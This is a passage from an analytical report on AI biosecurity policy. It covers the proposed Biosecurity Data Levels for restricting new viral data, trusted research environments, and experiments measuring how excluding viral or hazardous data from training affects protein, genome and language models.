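Outsiders to the license can sometimes be liable under other areas of law. An insurer that persuaded the researcher to break the license might be liable for encouraging the breach, and one that knew the weights were confidential might be liable for using them. If copyright protects the weights, their owner may be able to take legal action against people who use them without a valid license. Whether copyright applies is unsettled, since a training program rather than a person sets the numbers. A stranger who finds the weights on a public website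 and knows nothing of their history faces much less legal risk.

A law binds people whether or not they agree to it, so the EU could have closed this gap by forbidding insurers to use models trained on permit data. Article 54 instead applies to the people who process the data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal to extend purpose limitation to models would also cover later holders, but a regulator would still need a way to tell what a model had been trained on.

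## Biosecurity Data Levels: restricting data because of what models learn from it

The access rules described so far protect people's records or forbid certain uses. In February 2026, researchers in the US and UK proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, which would instead restrict a small share of new data about viruses because an AI model trained on it might help someone start a pandemic. Custodians have usually had little reason to refuse anyone data about viruses, since it doesn't raise privacy concerns. The proposal is the clearest attempt so far to control data in order to limit what models can do, though no government appears to have adopted it.

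### Data as a point of control

Governments that want to oversee powerful AI have mostly focused on computing power. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A US order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 used a threshold of 10²⁶. Gupta and colleagues object that such thresholds go out of date because researchers keep finding ways to get better results with less computation. On one standard image recognition test, researchers raised accuracy from 81.8 to 84.4 percent in under a year while cutting computation by 42 percent. Computing thresholds suit biology especially badly. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that specialized biological models are smaller than leading language models and easier to train.

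*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes two ways a government could regulate sensitive training data. Developers who train on certain data could have to report it and submit the model for testing. Or a public or private body could hold the data and admit only vetted researchers, ideally with some means of tracing leaks. Caputo doubts that data will be the main limit on AI progress, partly because developers can make synthetic data, but thinks data controls could be effective in fields where a risky capability depends on specialized data.

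Users can, however, connect a model to data it never trained on. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026) lists access to restricted assets among the ways a model can gain abilities after training, alongside more computing power during use and better software around the model. Controlling all access to the data therefore gives a custodian more protection than only forbidding training on it.

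### From Asilomar to five levels

In 1975, geneticists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions for combining DNA from different organisms. Around a conference marking the meeting's 50th anniversary, more than 100 researchers endorsed a call for data controls to keep AI from contributing to harms such as bioweapons. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, took up that call. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), described the levels and controls in more detail.

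The 100 researchers endorsed the general call, not the five levels, which are the work of the two papers' 15 authors. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) made support for the framework look broader than it is by reporting that the researchers had endorsed it.

The levels run from 0 to 4. Their names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are unrelated, so work in a high-security laboratory doesn't automatically produce high-level data. The table below simplifies the companion paper's categories and controls.

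| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who gets access | Main security measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users under managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behavior |
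| 2 | Worrying traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | People with accredited identities | Physical security keys, hidden marks for tracing leaks |
| 3 | Worrying traits of viruses likely to infect people | People with an approved use | A TRE, decoy records, live risk scoring |
| 4 | Changes that would make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | People screened in advance | A TRE with stricter identity checks and a full record of the data's history |

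Most of the security measures come from ordinary cybersecurity. A provider might get an alert when a researcher downloads far more than usual in the week before leaving a job. It might also plant decoy records that no legitimate project needs, to expose anyone who opens them. One drawback is that an honest scientist might include a decoy in an analysis.

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that much of this isn't ready. They concede that keeping sensitive data masked throughout a research project "may be very difficult or impossible." Hidden marks don't reliably survive editing, and Level 3 also calls for hardware that hides data even from the system's administrators. The controls for the upper levels are closer to a research agenda than to a specification that a database could implement next year.

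### Keeping dangerous weights inside

At levels 3 and 4, researchers would have to work in a trusted research environment (TRE). Bloomfield and colleagues keep the Five Safes but would also have staff check for danger. The TRE would sort data by hazard, give each project only the data it needs, and refuse projects with unduly dangerous aims. Airlock checks would cover hazardous sequences and instructions as well as personal information.

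For models trained on high-hazard data, the TRE would also bar researchers from exporting the weights. Genomics England already has such a ban to protect patient privacy, and might lift it if someone proved that a model reveals nothing about any patient. That proof wouldn't justify exporting a model of dangerous viruses, because the worry there is about general knowledge the model has learned correctly. Differential privacy wouldn't help either, since it is meant to preserve broad patterns.

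Less hazardous models could presumably leave the TRE. The companion paper suggests that a TRE could require safety tests before a model's release and make developers agree to safeguards on its use. These tests would review the model's capabilities, which the privacy airlocks do not do.

Training AI models in trusted research environments (TREs) would be expensive. Existing TREs have supported plenty of health research but not large AI training runs, as Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge. They want Congress to fund a shared platform, since small laboratories couldn't afford to build their own, with user fees helping to cover its running costs. UK Biobank has struggled to provide enough graphics processors, which suggests that supplying the computing power would be hard even with funding.

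All of Us, an NIH program that collects health data from American volunteers, is a partial precedent. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), researchers can build a model in the program's online workbench but can't take it out. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, think this restriction may make All of Us a poor example for biological data in general. But they see it as a useful example of controlling everything from the data to how people use the finished tool, which the top two levels would require.

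### The Pathogen Data Board

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board that would write the rules for which data belongs at which level and revise them regularly. The board would include experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics.

If a laboratory planned to measure how hundreds of variants of a virus behave, the lead scientist would determine the dataset's Biosecurity Data Level before collecting any data, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. A university or regional committee would then review that decision by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would review the most worrying kinds of experiments. A scientist who disagreed with a ruling could appeal to an independent body, as companies can with some Environmental Protection Agency decisions.

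The design responds to complaints about earlier oversight. Many US biosafety rules bind only laboratories that take government grants, so the Board's rules would also cover private companies. NIH both funds research and polices it, so the Board would be separate from NIH. NIH's data access committees are a model for screening requests but also a warning, because they can take months and leave refused applicants little chance of appeal.

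The proposal doesn't specify how long the deadline is or what happens when a committee misses it. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an overworked committee could release dangerous data by default, but if it counts as refusal, the deadline does little to help the scientist.

Bloomfield and colleagues criticize existing US policy for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated," a standard they consider too vague. But they define all four restricted levels by what a dataset is "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model. They expect the Board to replace this wording with objective rules about virus families, types of measurement and quantities of data. Until it does, the levels have the same problem as the existing policy.

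### Does capability depend on particular data?

The case for the levels rests on a short chain of premises:

1. A model's dangerous biological capabilities depend on particular kinds of data.
2. That data is scarce and costly to make.
3. Most of it doesn't exist yet.
4. A gate on new data can therefore keep the capabilities from spreading.

The National Academies accept part of premise 1. Most of the relevant rules of biology are unknown, so models have to learn them from measurements. A chess program, by contrast, can improve without new data because programmers know all the rules. When developers have left viral data out of training, their models have also done worse on tasks involving viruses.

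But the National Academies deny that anyone can identify the risky data in advance. Researchers struggle to tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to a given prediction. A model that can recognize what makes a virus harmful may also be able to confirm that a virus used to carry a vaccine is harmless, and no one knows which records to remove to block the first ability and keep the second. The main option left is to exclude large swaths of data, which the National Academies consider impractical and more likely to hinder research, since the most competitive models train on everything available.

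Part of this objection doesn't apply to the proposal. The levels sort data by broad category, so the Board wouldn't need to identify individual records. An approved vaccine researcher could also still train on the whole dataset, because the data would be restricted rather than deleted. The objection about definition is stronger, since the Board would still have to draw lines between categories with little evidence about which ones matter most. Bloomfield and colleagues describe their levels as hypotheses and ask for experiments that add or remove particular datasets and measure the result.

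The researchers who proposed the levels also raise the most serious doubt about them. They assume that laboratory measurements of what viruses do are especially important, and that genetic sequences alone teach a model much less. Yet several existing models predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. The researchers say the framework would need revision if large models can generalize well enough from sequences.

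I expect that revision would be drastic. Most viral sequences are already public, so if they turn out to be enough, the data that matters has already been released, and premise 3 fails along with premise 1. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports a similar doubt among experts, who note that design methods often rely on unrelated or widely accessible data.

### Scarce, costly and mostly not yet made

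There is better evidence that the data is scarce. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on the National Academies' report, explains that databases hold millions of viral sequences but link few of them to detailed measurements of how the viruses behave. The commentary calls this reassuring because the data needed to train models for some worrying capabilities is lacking.

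Measurements also require skilled staff and specialized machines. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological threats, point out that the US has put export controls on some advanced laboratory equipment to limit the data that rival countries can generate. These controls apply before the data exists, by restricting access to the instruments that produce it.

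This kind of data may not stay scarce, though. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, a 2025 paper by several of the researchers who proposed the levels, describes it as a current barrier but warns that machines can do a growing share of the laboratory work. Customers can already rent automated laboratories remotely, and AI agents can help plan experiments. If measurements become cheap, a developer that was refused access could commission its own. Restricting access would then only delay developers, and nobody has a good estimate of how long.

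Premise 3 explains why the proposal covers only new data. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, so Bloomfield and colleagues would not restrict data that is already published. Much of the data has yet to be generated. Even for the virus that causes Covid-19, comprehensive datasets cover only a small fraction of possible mutations, according to the commentary.

A developer may not need the withheld data. In the earlier formula, D is the data that laboratories will produce in the coming years, and D′ is what anyone can download today. Restricting D is useful only if models trained on it turn out to be much more dangerous than models trained on D′. Researchers can test this on small samples, but they can't measure the full difference until the data exists, and by then it's too late to decide whether to publish it. This is a fair argument for caution, but it is also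 why critics can reasonably say that restrictions would certainly burden research for speculative benefits.

Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, an author of both papers, told Axios that people have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do. Pannu argued that it is therefore worth trying to prevent the worst outcomes, even without knowing when they might happen.

### Would a gate on new data hold?

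One leaked dataset or model could cause a disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that each approved laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking its copy in a given year. With 200 laboratories, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 18 percent. With 20 laboratories it is about 2 percent, but over ten years it rises to about 18 percent. This risk is a reason to keep the most dangerous data in a TRE, as the proposal does, instead of sending copies to many trusted people. UK Biobank's experience with downloads also supports this approach.

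Other countries could also undermine these restrictions. *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, an interview with Pannu and the lawyer Doni Bloomfield, says that US laboratories generate most of the data that would fall in the higher levels. A US rule alone could therefore do a lot at first. In the long run, the companion paper says, the framework can work only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. The European Health Data Space favors open sharing of pathogen genomes, which conflicts with restricting at least some of this data. Access rules also would not stop a government from making its own measurements for a weapons program.

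Restricting access to data could still be useful if it only slows people down. Developers who want to publish a model's weights sometimes leave viral data out of training, and the AI Security Institute found in October 2026 that this works but that fine-tuning can undo it. Restoring the missing capability requires suitable data. If that data is hard to get, the precaution lasts longer and there is less reason to keep the model closed. Bloomfield and colleagues make this argument to supporters of open models, who might otherwise see the levels as a threat.

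Even an advisory list would help somewhat. Pannu told Axios that developers have no expert guidance on which data is risky, so some make their best guess and leave out viral data. The Board's classifications would also show what kinds of data laboratories were about to produce. The National Academies regard new datasets as a leading indicator of new AI capabilities, so that information could give governments some warning even if the access restrictions later failed.

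### The outbreak exception

Restricting data about viruses could lead to more deaths when a new one appears. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia that otherwise praises the proposal, applies the levels to early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how it infected cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Data from some of those laboratory studies might have fallen in level 3 or 4.

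In *Science*, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that expert panels could lift restrictions during an outbreak. The companion paper proposes removing restrictions for any pathogen causing a "significant and ongoing" outbreak.

The blog post's objection is about timing. In January 2020, a panel would have had to decide whether to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how far the virus would spread, and it might not even have met yet. Ordinary review would have been far too slow, since a 90-day review that started when scientists shared the genome would have finished on 9 April, about a month after the WHO declared a pandemic. Waiting for an official emergency would have been quicker, but the US didn't declare one until 31 January, about three weeks after the genome was shared.

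Access could instead open automatically, for example when health authorities report a cluster of unexplained infections, and a panel could decide later whether to close it. But closing it later would achieve little, because whatever scientists publish during an outbreak stays public. Each such exception would permanently release data about a virus now known to spread among people.

One compromise would keep the data in the TRE but admit many more researchers within hours. That would preserve some control, but it would require a system that can check identities very quickly, and it might exclude the laboratories closest to the outbreak if they were not accredited. The WHO stresses that countries need to share pathogen genomes to detect and respond to epidemics, so a good exception would probably restrict genomes less than the rarer and more hazardous measurements.

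### What has happened since February 2026

The nearest thing to a US response came on 20 July, with the government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy bans federal funding for experiments that make biological agents more dangerous in certain ways, and sends borderline proposals to a single independent review body, which should normally answer within 90 days. Purely computational research remains allowed, even when it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country or organization on a list of concern. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the administration chose to monitor AI in biology instead of withholding funding from it.

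The policy leaves a little room for data controls, since researchers with borderline proposals must submit a plan for reducing risks, which can include limits on how they share information. A reviewer could presumably use this to ask a laboratory to keep a dataset private. But the review starts from the danger of the experiment, so it could miss a set of individually harmless experiments whose results together make good training data.

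Bloomfield and colleagues had suggested that NIH could write the first rules itself if Congress was slow. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a broad new biosafety policy, but its stated scope is laboratory research with known or potential biohazards, not training data.

The idea has gained some support outside government. In August, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommended that NIH extend the tiered system it uses for human genomes to more of the biological data used in AI training. They also want Congress to create a central office for such data and require leading AI developers to disclose which categories of the data they train on. They are more positive about NIH's access system than Bloomfield and colleagues are, although they too want faster routes for accredited researchers. In May, *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) called for a unified, tiered set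 of data use agreements to replace federal agencies' incompatible ones.

Much of the activity in Congress is about making data easier to use. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* calls for a single point of entry where researchers can find high-quality biological data, and for standards that make the data ready for AI. Members of both chambers introduced bills in June to designate biological data a strategic national resource. Making data easier to use is compatible in principle with restricting sensitive data, because a single entry point is also a convenient place to check who is requesting access. Without such checks, though, it would mostly make it easier for everyone to train models on the data.

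Databases have changed little, as far as the public record shows. In their August survey of major collections, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues still listed sequence databases as mostly public and the main examples of structural and functional data as fully public. The controlled collections were mainly human genomes and health records, which are restricted to protect privacy.

In October, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments for a laboratory that will use AI to make Britain more resilient to biological threats.

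The strictest new US control applies to physical DNA. On 5 November the White House released a policy that requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI model developers. This screening can stop someone from ordering a dangerous design, but it doesn't stop the model that produced the design from spreading.

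## Biological models trained without viral data

The Biosecurity Data Levels are based on the assumption that a model will be worse at working with viruses if it never trains on certain viral data. Developers can test this without waiting for a law by leaving viral data out of their own training sets. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 left such data out as a precaution. In October 2026, a more systematic experiment measured how much skill different models lose when viral data is excluded.

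### How these models work and how researchers score them

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Biologists write each of the 20 common amino acids as a letter, and a protein as a string of letters. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings, learning to predict hidden letters from the rest. A genome language model trains similarly on DNA, which has only four letters. Evo 2, for example, learns to predict the next letter in a sequence.

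The training data has no labels for what the proteins do. But evolution tends to discard proteins that don't work, so a model that learns which letters usually occur together also learns something about which proteins work.

One common score is perplexity, which measures how well the model guesses. If the model gives the correct letter a probability pᵢ at each of N hidden positions, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

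A model that guesses at random among 20 amino acids has a perplexity of 20, and a perfect model has a perplexity of 1. A perplexity of 5 means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely amino acids. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and lower values are better for both measures.

The other common score compares the model with laboratory measurements. A laboratory makes many versions of one protein, each with a small change, and measures how well each version works. The model ranks the same versions by how plausible it finds them. Spearman's rank correlation then measures how well the two rankings agree. If there are n versions with no ties, and d is the difference between a version's two ranks, the correlation is

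ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose the laboratory ranks five versions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four versions are one place off, so the squared differences in rank sum to 4 and ρ is 0.8. ρ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones, and −1 for opposite ones.

The laboratory comparison is closer to how people would use a model. A vaccine researcher might want to know which mutations a viral protein can tolerate, because those mutations could appear in future strains. The same knowledge could help someone who wants to cause harm, which is why some developers prefer that their models not have it.

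### What ESM3 and Evo 2 left out

ESM3 is a family of protein models. Before releasing the weights of a version with 1.4 billion parameters, its developers removed 10.6 million sequences from the training data that were unique to viruses or came from organisms on the US government's list of dangerous agents and toxins. They also removed about 14 percent of the keywords that users can prompt the model with, because those keywords related to viruses or toxins.

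The developers then trained a comparison model with the same computing power and no filter. For viral proteins, the average rank correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements was 0.28 without the filter and 0.17 with it. For other proteins, it fell only from 0.46 to 0.45. A standard table of how often amino acids replace one another in nature also scores about 0.17 on viral proteins, though it contains no information about any particular protein family. By this measure, the filtered model contained almost no information specific to the viral proteins in the test.

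The filter had much less effect on the model's ability to predict the three-dimensional shape of viral proteins. The score fell only from 0.60 to 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1. Viral proteins fold according to the same physics as other proteins, so the model could presumably learn a good deal about their shapes from the proteins still in its training data.

Evo 2 comes from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California. Its developers trained it on more than 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code from over 128,000 genomes, according to the institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). They left out viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and fungi, but kept viruses that infect only bacteria. "We just wanted to be extra careful," Brian Hie, one of the developers, told The New York Times (2026).

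Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a look back at the model's first year, reports that the exclusion weakened both language modeling and prediction on human viruses. In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the sequences Evo 2 generated for pathogenic viral proteins were "effectively random." The model can do far better with viruses that infect bacteria. Arc's researchers tested 285 of its designs for such a virus, and 16 worked. They had first specialized the model for that kind of virus, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the success suggests that the random output wasn't due to a general inability to write viral genomes.

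It is harder to say how much of Evo 2's weakness comes from the exclusion, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with. Models tend to do badly on viruses even without filtering. The unfiltered ESM3 model, for example, scored 0.28 on viral proteins and 0.46 on others. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) found that the ESM models place viral proteins between cellular proteins, which they model well, and random strings of letters. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also notes that large biological models still struggle to predict the effects of viral mutations. A low score on viruses is therefore weak evidence that a filter worked, unless someone has also trained the same model without the filter.

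### The October 2026 experiment

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained those comparison models at several sizes. Several of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute. Two of the researchers, Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook, also helped write the companion paper on the Biosecurity Data Levels, so the experiment isn't entirely independent of the proposal it bears on.

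They used the design of ESM-2, an older and very widely used relative of ESM3, and trained models from scratch at five sizes: 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. At each size they trained one model on the full dataset and others on filtered versions of it, for the same number of steps. The filters, which the researchers call tiers, fit inside one another. From narrowest to widest, they remove proteins from:

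- viruses that infect humans (tier 3)
- viruses that infect any complex organism, such as an animal or a plant (tier 2)
- all viruses (tier 1)
- all viruses, plus close relatives of viral proteins found in other organisms (tier 0)

The researchers defined two even narrower groups, viral pathogens of concern and influenza A, but used them only for testing. At 3 billion parameters, they trained only the unfiltered model and the models with the two widest filters.

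They tested the models on guessing hidden letters, ranking mutations, and predicting which distant parts of a protein's chain touch when it folds. The table gives some of the main results, each compared with an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Task | Model and filter | Change on viral proteins | Change on other proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing hidden letters (loss, lower is better) | 650 million, tier 0 | 0.161 higher | Within 0.006 |
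| Ranking mutations (rank correlation) | 3 billion, tier 1 | 0.124 lower | Almost none |
| Predicting contacts (precision) | 3 billion, tier 1 | 2.8 percentage points lower | 0.6 percentage points higher |

A loss 0.161 higher on viral proteins means a perplexity about 17 percent higher, while the change on other proteins is less than 1 percent, so the filter was quite selective. In this experiment, the researchers could exclude every known virus in the dataset with almost no harm to work on anything else, despite the National Academies' worry that broad exclusions would hinder research. Virologists would still lose out, and so might people who use viruses as tools. Crook told The New York Times that "a lot of our science rests on viruses as technology," such as the modified viruses that carry genes into patients' cells.

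The effect grew with model size. Maiwald and colleagues found a clear loss in mutation ranking only in the two largest models, of 0.068 at 650 million parameters and 0.124 at 3 billion. The ESM3 developers found a drop of 0.11 at 1.4 billion parameters, which fits between these results, although the two teams used different models and slightly different tests.

Filtering affects larger models more because it withholds most of the improvement on viral proteins that normally comes with size. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while the filtered model's rose by only 0.071. On other proteins, the two improved almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231. The filtered model kept about 36 percent of the improvement on viral proteins, but this estimate is rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 60 percent. A developer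 who tests a filter only on a small model could easily conclude that it does nothing.

### Which viruses the filter affected

The drop varied widely between virus families. The test of ranking mutations covered 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins. On the six sets for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, the largest model's correlation fell by 0.342 on average. Those six sets account for more than half of the total drop. Retroviruses were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any drop, and some other families showed almost none.

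This pattern is probably due in large part to retroviruses being the viral family that the unfiltered models predict best, since a filter can't remove an ability the model would never have had. But the pattern makes the headline number hard to interpret for anyone worried about pandemics. When the researchers tested how well the models guessed hidden letters in protein sequences, most of the filter's effect was on proteins from viruses that infect humans but aren't on their list of pathogens of concern.

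Narrow filters were surprisingly effective. The widest filter removed 4.8 percent of the dataset's entries, about 42 times as many as the narrowest, which removed 0.11 percent. Yet at 650 million parameters, the widest filter raised the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much as the narrowest did. The gap between wide and narrow filters was larger in larger models, so this result may be a poor guide to how wide a filter a much bigger model would need.

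When the researchers removed only some viral families, the models' performance dropped mostly on those families. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict particular data, because it suggests that the models weren't simply inferring the missing families from the rest. It also means that restricting data on one family would do little to limit what models can do with the others. Maiwald and colleagues draw this implication for the Biosecurity Data Levels.

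In *ViroBench*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support from genome models. They tested 66 models on 58,314 viral sequences, grouping the models by how much viral data their developers had used. They conclude that diverse training data matters more for these tasks than model size. In one comparison, a small model retrained on more diverse data outperformed the much larger original by 67.5 percent. The 66 models differ in many other ways, so comparing them isolates the effect of training data less well than the October experiment did, but the retrained model's result is consistent with that experiment.

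The October results have some limitations. The researchers trained each model only once, so they can't say how much the scores would vary by chance between runs. They used a single model design, which does relatively poorly on viruses. They also trained for 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. The effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped, so they expect that longer training would have increased it.

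Further training on the excluded data can restore at least part of the lost capability. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering can selectively suppress a capability but "does not by itself constitute a robust safeguard," and that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary. For this reason, they withheld their trained models, filtered datasets and fine-tuning code.

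### One developer's exclusion while the data stays open

Even if a filter were permanent, it would only change the models of developers who chose to use it, and few do. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey from February 2026, covers 1,196 models, most released since September 2024. Only 3.2 percent have any documented safeguard. Among models that aren't leading general-purpose chatbots, the figure is 1.4 percent, and about a third of the models with safeguards filter their training data, or roughly one model in 200 overall in this group. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because many of the models are for drug design and have no obvious use for viral sequences. Still, ESM3 and Evo 2 are clearly exceptions in filtering their data.

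The October experiment measures B(D) − B(D′) in the earlier formula for a gate's effect, and the difference is 0.124. But any developer can get public viral sequences, so q is essentially 1 and the gate's effect is essentially zero.

This would be difficult to fix by persuading developers one at a time. Epoch AI found that universities produce the vast majority of these models, so there is no small group of companies that could agree on a common filter. About one model in five is a fine-tuned version of an existing one, and the most common starting point is ESM-2, whose developers did not exclude viruses. Someone who finds Evo 2 unhelpful on human viruses can use another model instead of repairing it. According to NTI, purpose-built tools still outperform the large general models on specific tasks.

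Excluding viral data has some value as a default. Users had downloaded the Evo models more than 100,000 times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face by March 2026, and most presumably use them without modification. But exclusion protects least against the skilled, determined people biosecurity experts tend to worry about most.

The team behind ESM3, now at the research organization Biohub, has since relied more on safeguards other than removing training data. *A world model of protein biology* describes a new generation of models, which Biohub released with open weights in May 2026 after a risk assessment. On Biohub's website, software detects and restricts requests that involve controlled pathogens and toxins, and researchers with a good reason can apply for fuller access. This hinders virologists less than removing the data would, but the restrictions don't apply to anyone who runs the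 downloaded weights.

The October results somewhat strengthen the case for restricting new data at the source, as the Biosecurity Data Levels would, because the models became good at a viral family only with data from that family. One drawback is that outsiders would find it harder to judge what a model can do. A 2026 commentary, *The time window before biological AI spreads*, makes this point about models trained on proprietary or state-controlled data.

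### Lower scores, less dangerous models and a safer world

The experiments with ESM-2 and ESM3 provide good evidence that excluding viral data makes a model score worse on viral tasks. They don't test whether it also makes the model less useful to someone who wants to cause harm, or whether the world is safer as a result. People who discuss these exclusions often don't distinguish between these three claims.

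Maiwald and colleagues measured "capability on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm," and they note that no benchmark converts one into the other for this kind of model. A drop of 0.124 in an average correlation might reflect the loss of exactly the prediction an attacker needs, or it might come almost entirely from proteins no attacker would care about. The second is a real possibility because the loss was concentrated in retroviruses. A small drop would not show that a filter had failed, either, because removing one crucial skill might hardly change an average over dozens of proteins.

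Perplexity is an even less direct guide to what a model can do. Ye and colleagues found that genome models can assign high probability to viral sequences and still generate sequences that don't make biological sense. Since a good perplexity score doesn't show that a model can write a working gene, a somewhat worse score after filtering isn't enough to conclude that the model is safe.

Arc's tests of what Evo 2 generates come closer to measuring harm, because they examine the model's output for dangerous proteins instead of its average accuracy. But they examined only sequences, and an attacker would also need laboratory skills, materials and a way past other safeguards. The National Academies describe a more direct test, the uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with an AI model and a similar group attempts it without. Researchers could compare a filtered and an unfiltered model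 this way, using a harmless task as a stand-in, but none of the exclusion experiments did. The National Academies also warn that most biosecurity assessments of chatbots measure how well they answer scientific questions, and that it is unclear how well such results predict real help for an attacker.

Experiments on a single model can't show whether excluding viral data makes the world safer, because that depends on whether people who would misuse the model switch to another and on how much the exclusion hampers defense. Predicting how a virus will mutate is also useful for designing vaccines and monitoring outbreaks. If defenders mostly use the filtered model because it is convenient, while a rare attacker takes the trouble to find an unfiltered one, the exclusion could make the filtered model less dangerous but leave people slightly worse protected.

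## Language models trained without hazardous text

Developers of language models can also leave out dangerous material, but it is harder to find than viral data. Protein databases record which organism each sequence came from, so developers can search for viruses by name. Web text has no such labels, and a passage that would help someone plan an attack might be in a journal article, a lecture transcript or an exam question.

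Large companies do some of this filtering but publish few details. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model mentions removing hazardous biosecurity text before pretraining. Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI told the magazine that such companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from a few experiments and one commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

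### How a developer filters a corpus

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe their filter in unusual detail in *Deep Ignorance*. They started with a keyword screen that took little compute. To build the keyword list, they used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology, then pruned the list to 6,178 terms. Any document with at least two of these terms needed a closer look. About 92 percent of documents had fewer than two and stayed in the corpus without further checks.

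Keyword filtering is crude because the list includes terms such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly," which flag plenty of ordinary medical research. A classifier, a small model trained on examples of hazardous and harmless documents, can then score each flagged document from 0 to 1. The developer removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold. O'Brien and colleagues set theirs at 0.0105, low enough to remove many documents that the classifier scored as probably harmless. Even the most compute-intensive version of their filter added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

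To illustrate the tradeoff with invented numbers, suppose a corpus of a million documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones. The keyword screen flags 980 of these and 79,020 harmless documents. With a low threshold, the classifier removes 95 percent of the flagged hazardous documents and 5 percent of the flagged harmless ones. With a high threshold, those figures fall to 80 percent and 0.5 percent.

| Filter | Hazardous documents left in | Harmless documents removed |
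|---|---|---|
| Keywords only | 20 | 79,020 |
| Keywords, then classifier with low threshold | 69 | 3,951 |
| Keywords, then classifier with high threshold | 216 | 395 |

With the low threshold, the filter removes 93 percent of hazardous documents (its recall). Only 19 percent of the documents it removes are hazardous (its precision), because harmless documents far outnumber hazardous ones.

Test scores for filters are easy to misread. The keyword screen in *Deep Ignorance* had a recall of 98 percent and a precision of 44 or 58 percent, depending on the test set. But more than a third of the documents in the harder test set were hazardous. Hazardous documents are presumably much rarer on the web, so the screen's precision would be lower there, meaning it would discard more harmless text for each hazardous document it caught.

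A low miss rate can also leave many hazardous documents in a large corpus. The main corpus in *Deep Ignorance* had about 410 million documents, so a filter that missed 69 hazardous documents per million, as in the example, would let about 28,000 through.

### What the *Deep Ignorance* models didn't know

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data. The last 50 billion tokens came from a second stage with more scientific text and question-and-answer material. The researchers repeated a little of the filtered models' data so that those models trained for as long as the unfiltered one.

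O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with a public test that has four possible answers per question. Experts wrote it to cover biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The test was easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, and three other models all chose the correct answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the question text. The researchers dropped those 405 questions from their multiple-choice test. They also ran a version that presents each answer separately and measures the probability the model assigns to it.

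The table gives results for three of the models. Guessing would score 25 percent on either hazardous test.

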